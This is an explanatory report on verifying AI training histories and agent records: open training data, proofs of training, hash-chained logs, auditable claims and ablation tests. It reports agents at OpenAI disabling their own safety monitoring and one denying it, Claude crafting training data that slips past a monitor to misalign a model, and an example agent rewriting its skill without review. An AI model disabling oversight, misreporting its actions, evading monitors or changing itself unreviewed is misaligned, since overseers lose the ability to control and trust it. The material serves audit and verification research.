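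A higher score may not mean a new ability. Researchers often study reinforcement learning on models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such a model's midtraining data may contain the test questions, and that rewards unrelated to the right answer can then improve the score as much as correct rewards do. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning records would think that reinforcement learning had taught the model mathematics. To let others rule this out, the institute released RL-Zero, a set of models for which it had removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and all earlier training data.

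### A model with its training records published

The institute published Olmo 3's training text, the larger pools it chose that text from, the code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers use them to trace a model's development stage by stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) covers six Olmo models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model it lists four versions, with a hash to identify the exact files: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference tuning and the final model. If one of these models had a goblin habit, an outsider could ask all four versions the same questions and see at which stage the habit appeared.

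The institute also has a tool that matches a model's words to its training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes how the tool highlights passages in a response that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For one 32-billion-parameter model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. With Olmo 3, people can do the same for the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

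A match proves that the text was in the training data, which no one can prove for most commercial models. But it is weak evidence that the text caused the response. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, as "goblin" would in fairy tales, and a model can learn a method from documents that share no wording with its answer. Post-training data makes up only about 0.03% of the text that the tool searches. The reward, which was the cause in OpenAI's case, isn't text, so the tool can't find it.

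To find out whether a particular dataset produced an ability, researchers would have to train the model again without it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole training process took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor per hour. Repeating only post-training from a published checkpoint would be much cheaper, since it took about 9 of those days. But testing pretraining datasets one by one would mean repeating pretraining each time, which few people outside a well-funded laboratory could afford.

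Other uncertainties would remain even with unlimited money:

- **Chance.** Training from a different random start gives different weights. Even repeating the same calculation may not give an identical result, because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, some features of the hardware are not deterministic.
- **Earlier research.** The 56 days cover the final recipe. They leave out the work that led to it, and the reasons for a choice may lie in an experiment from months before.
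- **Other models' output.** Some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples are synthetic. When another developer's model writes such examples, the history continues into that model's training, which may be secret.

The main limitation is that these models are far weaker than the ones outsiders most need to understand. When it came out, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B was the strongest reasoning model with fully public training, but it was slightly behind the best open-weight models of its size. Ettinger and colleagues name three other fully open families, Marin, Apertus and K2-V2, and none comes from a company with a frontier model. If only frontier models have an ability, nobody can use these fully open models to study how it formed.

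### Proving a history without publishing it

A developer that won't publish its training data might still be able to prove some facts about it. Most methods for doing this begin with a commitment, such as a published hash, which fixes the content of a file without revealing it. The developer commits to its records during training, and a verifier later checks a sample of them. The methods differ in what they check, and so far none has been used on a model close to the size of a frontier model.

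#### Repeating parts of the training

In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each, and checks whether the result is close to the next one. Faking the record was supposed to take at least as much computation as honest training, but later researchers showed that it could take less.

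Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have a recent version. The developer first posts a blueprint with the dataset, settings and procedure, then commits to its checkpoints as training proceeds. The verifier trains a reference model from the same blueprint and compares statistics from the two runs. These statistics revealed some kinds of tampering, but they could not distinguish an honest run from an invented one that copied genuine statistics. Only repeating the training steps caught that. If the developer has faked a share *s* of the stretches and the verifier repeats *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

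$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If a tenth of the stretches are faked, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If one in a hundred is faked, the same chance takes 299 checks. The developer must commit to the stretches before learning which ones the verifier will check. This method is good at exposing developers who skipped most of the work but much worse at catching a few altered steps, which someone hiding a dangerous dataset might prefer.

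Checking a submission takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. The largest model in the tests had 500,000 parameters, and the bigger Olmo 3 model is about 64,000 times as large. Nguyen and colleagues also leave the search for a good blueprint out of the record, so their system can confirm that a run followed its blueprint but not how the developer arrived at it.

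*PoTS* (2025) checks a model during training for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. The auditor trains a model alongside the developer's and compares the two at the same steps. Because honest runs also differ, the auditor first repeats its own training with different random choices to learn how much difference is normal.

#### Accounting for the data

Proof-of-training-data is meant to show that the developer trained on the declared data and nothing else. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, and some earlier versions used this to let a verifier check the order of the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that this check is poor at detecting extra data, because a model can show the expected traces of every declared document and still have trained on others in between.

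*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists more ways to cheat. A developer might join records from different training runs, reorder the data, or start from weights chosen to make a false record look right. The work it reviews considered cheating through data and checkpoints, but not through training code. The paper also notes that one of the checks does not apply when training generates its own data, as reinforcement learning often does. This gap is serious because OpenAI's goblins came from reinforcement learning.

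Liu and Sharma's system logs every training update. Each entry has a fingerprint of the weights before and after, a hash of the data and a check on the optimizer (the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight). A signature links each entry to the one before, and the system reruns randomly chosen updates to check whether they give the recorded result. A verifier can use the log to check whether the developer trained on a particular text. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, logging made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. A regulator could check for a known dangerous document this way, but would need a copy of it, and a paraphrase would not match because its hash would be different.

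The signatures come from a small program that runs on the developer's own machines. The program is scrambled to stop the developer from extracting or altering it, and Liu and Sharma call the effectiveness of this scrambling an engineering assumption. A company with skilled staff, a strong motive and full control of the machines would be a hard test of that assumption.

With hardware attestation, a chip would do this job. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a statement of which program it has loaded. Comparing that statement with the approved training program takes the verifier almost no computation. However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to interfere with it. The signed statement also identifies only the program, not the data, so the program would have to hash each batch as it arrived.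 The 1.19 figure comes from the software version and doesn't indicate the overhead of hardware attestation.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. In principle, such a proof could cover a whole training run and leave almost nothing to trust, but it would take too long to produce. In an example from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a calculation for a small network that reads handwritten digits took 1.5 seconds, and the proof took 16.7 seconds. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image model VGG-11. The first OLMo trained for more than 500,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving 500,000 steps would take about 14 years, even if each were as small as a VGG-11 step.

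*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving out the training history. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score without showing its weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Such a proof could help date when a model became capable, though it would not show how. A developer that had committed to each checkpoint when it was new could later prove every checkpoint's score, and an outsider would see roughly when the score rose. But these scores measure things like how well the model predicts a given text, which is very different from whether an agent can break into a web shop.

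Other designs verify claims about data. In ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer proves that committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, and auditors can then request calculations on either. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answer to a dataset that an authority has certified. A hospital might want that assurance, but it is easier to show that a model used approved data than to show that it used no other data.

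| Method | What the verifier gets | Cost | Main weakness | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck | blueprint, run statistics, sampled checkpoints | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | can miss a few altered steps | 500,000 parameters |
| Training Witnesses | signed log of every update | up to 1.19 times the training time | relies on a scrambled program | 2 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | proof of each step | 15 minutes a step in Kaizen | far too slow | about 10 million |
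| zkLLMPoT | proof of a finished model's score | 131 seconds for the main operations | omits the training history | 13 billion |

### Clean data can still do harm

Even if one of these methods worked at full scale and proved a developer's data list correct, and a regulator then found nothing harmful in the data, training might still have made the model dangerous. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. It could practise against the monitor, which most attackers could not do, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

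*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar problem without an attacker trying to beat the screen. It tested two automated screens on two versions of some training material, only one of which made models misaligned. The screens flagged at most 2.25% of any set and could not distinguish the versions, because they look for harmful content and this content was harmless. They worked as designed on openly harmful medical and financial advice, flagging between 76% and 99% of it.

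Any such screen would also have missed the goblins. They came to light because the model's behaviour changed, and OpenAI then traced the change to the data and the reward. To find a dangerous tendency in the same way, a developer would need to test checkpoints from before and after training on each dataset, and keep them long enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

### Agents now write some of the record

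OpenAI's investigators had Codex compare the training outputs, so an agent helped to establish how its own company's models had gone wrong. Agents also do a growing share of the work that such investigations examine. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

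| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Success rates also depend on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

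The first of those two figures matters more for the record. When a training run misbehaves, whoever is watching decides whether to note it, ignore it or raise the alarm, and that decision may be the only trace of the problem a year later. If an agent made the decision, an investigator will want to know which model it ran on, what its instructions were and what it saw. The amount of material is also growing fast. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, far more work than anyone could read through.

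Agents can also design the training. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had agents develop post-training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced human researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A record of that training would describe a change that an agent designed, explained, and perhaps tested.

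An agent's account of its own work needs to be checked against other evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. A developer that lets agents run its training should therefore keep logs of their actions that the agents cannot edit.

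## Making records tamper-evident, and why that does not make them complete

The owner of a log can usually edit it as easily as a spreadsheet. Cryptography can make later edits detectable, and the software for this is cheap. But cryptography can't show that the owner recorded everything, and establishing that is often the harder problem for a history of how an agent became capable.

### Three entries and their hashes

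Take the security firm's web-shop skill. An engineer approved version 1 on 14 April, and the agent wrote version 2 on 7 May and version 3 on 19 May without review. To protect a log of these changes, the firm can store a hash with each entry. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses the common form

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

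where *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* in a fixed format, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

A toy version of SHA-256 that can be worked out by hand behaves in much the same way. Each entry is written as a number made of the day, the month, the version, and a 1 if someone reviewed it or a 0 if not, so the three entries become 14411, 7520 and 19530. An entry's hash is the remainder after putting the previous hash in front of its number and dividing by 997. The 14 April entry has no predecessor, so its hash is the remainder of 14411, which is 453. The 7 May hash is the remainder of 4537520, which is 173, and the 19 May hash is the remainder of 17319530, which is 643.

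Anyone with a copy of the log can repeat these sums and compare the results with the stored hashes.

| What the owner does | 14 April | 7 May | 19 May | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the honest log | 453 | 173 | 643 | passes |
| Marks version 2 as reviewed but leaves the hashes alone | 453 | 173, should be 174 | 643 | fails |
| Also corrects the hash of that entry | 453 | 174 | 643, should be 943 | fails |
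| Never enters version 2 at all | 453 | no entry | 895 | passes |
| Marks version 2 as reviewed and recalculates every later hash | 453 | 174 | 943 | passes |

(With the toy version, an owner could also cheat by adding 997 to an entry's number, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Nobody knows a comparable trick for SHA-256.)

The missing entry leaves a clue, because the log jumps from version 1 to version 3. Change logs have an advantage over action logs here. If every entry includes hashes of the skill's text before and after the change, the "before" hash of 19 May won't match the "after" hash of 14 April. An auditor can also hash the skill file now in use and compare it with the latest entry. But if the agent had rewritten the skill on 7 May and restored the old text a week later, the firm could leave out both changes and the log would show no sign of it.

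A digital signature identifies who made an entry. The firm signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops outsiders from forging entries in the firm's name, but the firm can still rebuild the chain and sign it again.

### Checkpoints that someone else holds

To expose a rebuilt chain, someone outside the firm needs an earlier hash, called a checkpoint. If the firm sends its client the number 643 on 19 May, the client can later see that the rebuilt log ends in 943 instead. That one number covers the whole history up to that day. The firm has to send it promptly, because a checkpoint doesn't protect against edits the firm made before sending it.

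Designers of agent logs acknowledge this limit. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that gives operators the latest hash to store elsewhere, and states that only such a copy can expose a rewrite of the whole log. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the log runs on the user's own computer, and anyone with full control of the machine could stop the software, edit the storage and rebuild the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that readers still have to trust an operator who runs the log.

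Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which kinds of tampering each layer of protection catches. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone caught every reordering, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event is chained to it. It also missed every fork, in which an owner keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people, because each version passes the check.

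The full recorder caught everything. It groups events into batches of 100 and hashes each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets an owner prove that one event was in a batch without showing the others. In Zhang's system, which also uses a Merkle tree, such a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, the size of 14 hashes. After hashing a batch, the full recorder publishes a checkpoint for it on a public blockchain. The perfect scores follow from how these structures work, so they mainly confirm that the software does what it should.

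In tests, mostly on synthetic workloads, recording an event took about 48 microseconds. Checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain network, at assumed prices. An agent's parts change far less often than the agent acts. A firm that made ten changes a week and published a checkpoint after each would spend about two cents a week.

Other places to keep a checkpoint are cheaper or simpler, but an outsider has to trust somebody different in each case:

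| Where the checkpoint is | Whom or what an outsider must trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the firm | the firm |
| In signed files that the firm delivers to a customer or auditor | the holder of the signing key |
| With a timestamping authority | the authority |
| In a transparency log, a public list that only grows | the log's operator |
| On a public blockchain | that the chain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it |

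Bindschaedler and colleagues think the blockchain's advantage is in disputes between organizations that never agreed on a referee. For a firm and its regular auditor, they think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be better.

Nobody can recover an entry from its hash, so a checkpoint cannot serve as a backup. This also helps privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the owner can destroy old content and the chain still passes its check.

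### Entries that nobody wrote

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events that reach it, but an action that bypasses it leaves no entry.

Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw studied a service that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one experiment, he set the database to report entries as saved before they were on disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed its check, because losing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

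The service's normal design avoids this by saving each decision before answering, and giving no answer if it can't. Shaw tested it in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and every decision that a client received was in the log. Saving each decision first slowed the service down. It took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a single customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second on Shaw's laptop. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached a client, so an entry doesn't prove that the call ran. The guarantee also depends on the right setting, because by default the product lets a call run when the service is down and records only that there was a gap.

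A firm could apply the same rule to changes, so that the harness loads a new skill only after the log has stored the entry. Speed would hardly matter, since no firm needs to make 58 skill updates a second.

Making a log tamper-evident does not help if the software writing it leaves things out or makes them up. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. SWE-agent, a popular harness, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 untampered runs.

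Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked models and people to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues routed all traffic between harness and model through a logging program that the harness didn't control, and also logged which processes started and which files changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. In the cleanest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The method also depends on the honesty of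 whoever runs the ledger, though in that test the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

This kind of ledger would be especially useful for a history of skills. A harness has to send a skill's instructions to the model before the model can follow them, so the ledger would contain every version of SKILL.md that the agent loaded, whatever the firm put in its own change log. The ledger might not contain a script from the same folder, because the harness can run the script without sending its text to the model.

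### What a record needs besides integrity

Protection against tampering answers only the last of the five questions that Nian and colleagues give the auditor. They turn each question into a condition:

| Condition | What an auditor must be able to establish |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it |
| Lifecycle coverage | what happened around each action, such as retries and approvals |
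| Policy checkability | whether the agent complied with a stated rule |
| Responsibility attribution | who or what started the chain that led to the action |
| Evidence integrity | whether anyone has changed the record |

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity from 0 to 3. A log at grade 0 has no protection, and at grade 1 nobody can delete or reorder its entries. At grade 2 a hash chain links the entries, and at grade 3 the log also has signatures. The scale has no grade for an outside checkpoint, so a firm that holds the only signing key could get the top grade and still be able to rebuild the whole log. Nian and colleagues do warn that signing an old log protects it only from that day on. If a security firm signs its change log in June, the signature can't show that the April entry is what the firm wrote in April.

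Nian and colleagues also state formally how a missing field makes a rule undecidable. Let *F*_π be the set of fields needed to check a rule π, and let *F̂*(*s*; *L*) be the fields that the log *L* keeps about a step *s*. Then

$$f \in F_\pi \ \text{ and } \ f \notin \hat F(s;L) \ \text{ for every relevant step } s \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(L) = \bot$$

where ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof takes one line. Checking the rule requires every field in *F*_π, and *f* is nowhere in the log. This is nearly true by definition, and the researchers themselves say it isn't deep. It is also a little too strict for some real rules. If a log shows that approval came a week after the skill went into service, an auditor doesn't need the approver's name to know that the firm broke its rule.

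The evidence that current agents fall short is indirect. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings from their scanner across six open-source agent projects, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that an insecure system can't be relied on to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scanner didn't test whether anyone could audit these projects. It also raises many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version on the personal agent OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as probably false. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate design for plugins, so the share of false alarms could be quite different in the six projects, but the 617 findings are still best read as unconfirmed warnings.

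They have better evidence that good records are practical. Their program Aegis intercepts tool calls, signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, including a policy check. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls. The same group built the scanner, Aegis and the method for tracing authorship in text, and it has not yet audited a complete system against all five conditions.

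The framework covers what agents do when they run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is the closest counterpart for changes to the model itself. It presents a hash-chained ledger that lists training runs, evaluations and deployments, with the approvals and waivers for each, to show what changed, when and who authorized it. A model provider could keep such a ledger while the firm keeps one for skills and tools. The ledger does not establish whether the training took place as described, which is what proofs of training try to do.

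### Claims that records can settle

In October 2026, members of the same group moved from single actions to the general statements that companies make about their agents. For Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the rule, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
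- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and whether the auditor can get them
- how the auditor will decide

Most public claims specify none of these, and legal logging requirements generally don't supply them either. The auditor reaches one of three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish one exception. It is supported if every action in the period is on record and complies. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

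Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email in March, somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorization server, whose log is complete, recorded no approval. The firm's rule counts only approvals from that server, so this email contradicts the claim for March. Separately, the agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The log passes its tamper check, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth email or a person used the same account.

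Audits of agents must meet three conditions from ordinary audit practice that agents make harder to satisfy. First, the auditor needs evidence that no actions went unrecorded, which usually comes from a record the agent doesn't write. Second, each approval must apply to the exact action, including details such as the recipient and the attachment, and the agent can't be the only one recording the approval. Third, the auditor must test separately whether the record is complete and whether it has been altered.

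Two different histories can produce the same log. In one, the agent sent two approved emails. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log's entries, hashes, signatures and any checkpoints are identical in both cases. Suppose the claim is that the agent sent only approved emails. An auditor who has only the log would have to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Cryptography applied to the agent's own entries therefore cannot justify "supported". Contradicting the claim is easier, because one exception is enough.

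The proof assumes an accurate, independent writer outside the control of the team that runs the agent. This writer can be another team at the same firm. The proof also requires certainty, whereas financial auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error. Zhao and colleagues do not address sampling and haven't tested the method on real records. The method is still useful for questioning sales claims. They advise buyers who hear "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

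### The method applied to a skill's history

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to what agents do and to how firms document and evaluate them, but not to how agents change. The application below is an extension, not part of their paper, and uses the invented records of the web-shop agent. Suppose the firm tells a client that "this agent's skills changed only through reviewed updates between March and June". An auditable version might look like this:

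| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Update rule, version 1: an engineer approves the exact text of each skill version, scripts included, before the agent first loads it |
| Changes and period | Every skill version that the agent loaded from 3 March to 9 June |
| Records and writers | Change log (the firm); approvals with a hash of the approved text (an outside code-hosting company); requests to the model (the model provider); scripts that ran (the client, who owns the test machine) |
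| Decision | Contradicted if the agent loaded a version that has no earlier approval in a complete approval log; supported if the records of loaded versions are complete and each has an earlier approval; otherwise undecidable |

The verdict depends on what the auditor receives:

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories from 3 March and 9 June | undecidable | they show a new skill but no approvals |
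| A signed change log that lists only version 1, and a matching checkpoint from the client | undecidable | leaving out later versions would not break any check |
| Also the provider's requests, with version 2 in use on 8 May, and a complete approval log without it | contradicted | one unreviewed version is enough |
| The same, but with the approvals for May lost | undecidable | the approval may have been among them |
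| Approvals for every version in the change log, but no requests from the provider | undecidable | the agent may have loaded another version |

With full records, the auditor would find the claim false, because the agent used version 2 and the engineer had approved only the text of version 1.

The most valuable evidence here is the provider's copy of the requests, but some providers delete it immediately, as their contracts with customers promise. A firm with such a contract could ask an outside company to log hashes of the skill text as it passes through, which would keep the conversations private.

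A verdict of "supported" would also not prove that the engineer read anything before clicking "approve". Like the rule, it would cover skill files but not memory.

### Tying an agent's identity to its tools and skills

An audit finds an unreviewed change months later, when the harm may already be done. Zhou proposes extending the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that an agent's certificate stops working as soon as such a change takes effect. The certificate names the model and contains one hash of a list of the agent's tools and skills, including the version, code hash and permissions of each. When the agent requests access to a system, such as a customer database, that system hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If they differ, the system denies access until a person or organization issues a new certificate. Verifying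 a certificate takes about 97 microseconds.

Under this scheme, the agent's edit on 7 May would have locked it out of any system that checks certificates. The sequence of certificates would also be a dated history of approved configurations. That is a good part of a formation record, but it would lack the reasons for each change and the evidence that the change worked. Zhou calls the list the agent's capabilities, but it establishes only which tools and skills the agent has, not how well it uses them.

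A match proves that the list is the one in the certificate. It leaves several things to trust:

- **The supplier of the list.** The verifier hashes a list that it receives. Whatever software compiles the list has to be honest about what the agent is really running.
- **Closed-source tools.** Zhou's scheme hashes only their public description, so it misses changes in what a tool does behind that description.
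- **Memory.** Zhou deliberately leaves memories and preferences out, since they change all the time and would invalidate the certificate constantly. An agent that learns a new procedure and saves it as a note keeps its certificate.
- **The model provider.** The certificate contains the model's name and version, not a hash of its weights. To detect a substitute, Zhou suggests giving the model recorded inputs again and comparing the answers.

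Such a comparison gives limited assurance. If all *n* test inputs give matching answers, then with 99% confidence the share of inputs on which the models differ is at most

$$1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

which is about 9% for 50 inputs and 2.3% for 200. The bound holds for inputs like those in the test. A substitute that behaves differently only on rare security jobs could easily pass.

### Registering records with an independent service

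A transparency service gives a record a date that its owner can't change later. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), from the internet standards body IETF, defines a general design for such services. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a software release, and registers it. The service adds the statement to a log that it can extend but not rewrite without detection, and returns a receipt. The document compares this to having a paper notarized.

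Microsoft offers such a service and explains how to check a receipt. The checker hashes the registered entry, combines the result step by step with the other hashes in the receipt to compute the root of the service's Merkle tree, and then checks the service's signature on that root. A service can also restrict who may register statements and in what format.

*Agent Accountability*, a draft in progress by Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), argues that operators should register records of agents' actions in this way. One of its reasons applies equally to records of how agents change. Agents accumulate memories and rewrite their own software, so the agent that acted may no longer exist in the same form by the time anyone investigates. A record registered on the day of the action keeps its original date and content.

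According to the draft, a receipt proves that a signed statement existed at a certain time. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, that the operator registered everything it should have, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere. If the security firm registered a false entry on 7 May stating that an engineer had reviewed version 2, the receipt would still be genuine. The firm could also register a different history of the same skill with a second service and show each history to a different client. Neither client would know unless they compared the histories they had been shown.

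## Testing which change produced an ability

Even if the security firm had kept a perfect log of every version of every part, and an auditor had confirmed it, the log wouldn't show which change enabled the agent to read other customers' orders. The harness, weights, tools and skill all changed between March and June, and a log can only show the order in which they changed. Similarly, a record of a single run can show that an agent opened a skill and then succeeded, but not that the skill caused the success, so Gao keeps a separate grade of evidence for effects measured in controlled trials.

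Developers have this problem with their own agents. In *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who create or maintain skills. One difficulty they found was telling whether a better output came from a new instruction or from ordinary variation between runs. Finding out requires an ablation, which means removing or restoring one part, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference.

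### A skill worth 10 points or 35

A simpler version of the firm's case has only two changes and uses invented success rates. The firm adds a skill for testing access to orders, and a system prompt instruction for the agent to look through its skills before it starts.

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 20% | 30% |
| New prompt | 25% | 60% |

If the firm changed the prompt first, adding the skill raised success from 25% to 60%, so a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 35 percentage points. If the firm added the skill first, success rose from 20% to 30%, and the skill seems to add only 10 points. Both measurements are correct. The agent seldom opens the skill without the new prompt, so 25 points of the total 40-point gain appear only when both changes are in place, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

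One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{10+35}{2} = 22.5 \qquad \text{prompt} = \frac{5+30}{2} = 17.5$$

This average is the Shapley value from game theory. The shares add up to the full 40 points because each change gets half of the 25 points that the two produce only in combination. That is a fair way to divide credit, but in no version of the agent does adding the skill raise success by 22.5 points. The average is also a poor guide to removing an ability. Removing the skill from the finished agent would lower success by 35 points, and removing the prompt line would lower it by 30, so either step would undo most of the gain.

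The firm's four changes have 16 possible combinations, and the firm could have made the changes in 24 different orders. Testing only the versions that existed, in date order, requires testing five versions, but it assigns credit based on only one of the 24 orders.

### Interactions in real agents

Two parts can also do the same job, so each appears to add little when the other is present. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent was given every combination of three tools: a search for definitions, feedback from Lean's compiler, and drafts from a specialized model. Search alone raised the share of faithful translations by 13.25 percentage points, but it added only 0.75 points, or three statements, when the agent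 already had compiler feedback. Drafts alone raised the share by 4.75 points, but lowered it by 2.5 points when the agent already had feedback.

The 13.25 figure slightly overstates search's contribution, because the version with no tools answered in one go instead of working in a loop. Between two versions that both had the drafting tool, search added 11.5 points. Either way, search would seem to matter a lot if it were ablated from an earlier version, but hardly at all if it were ablated from the finished agent.

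Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent parts, including tools, memory and a prompt to reflect on each step. In one set of runs with a small model on factual questions, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212. Adding it to an agent with both tools and instructions for structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Over ten sets of runs, the loss shrank to 0.040 and the gain to 0.005, so at least the gain was probably due to luck.

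Liu also found that adding up a fixed effect for each part explained 92% of the differences among the 32 combinations, and that with Claude Haiku 4.5 the tested combinations scored almost the same. Interactions between parts may therefore be the exception. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that changing one part at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim, and that testing combinations is for those with the resources to do it.

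Such tests can give clear answers. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a memory store redesign that changed the information in the index and two parts of the prompt at once. Tests of the combinations showed that the improvement came from the index change, which added about 0.20 to a score that reached 0.73, and found no clear effect from either prompt change.

### How many runs it takes

The success rates in the two-change example are exact because they are invented. A tester has to estimate real ones from a limited number of runs. The firm's agent succeeded in none of ten attempts in March and eight of ten in June, and luck alone would produce a gap like that less than once in a thousand times. Small changes are much harder to detect. If the true success rates of two versions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs needed for each version is about

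$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a drop from 60% to 57%, about the size of the one that led Anthropic to remove its length limit, takes roughly 4,200 runs per version. In the two-change example, 20 runs per version would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 60%, but detecting the prompt's own 5-point effect would take about 1,100. Detecting the 25-point interaction would take about 100 runs of each of the four versions.

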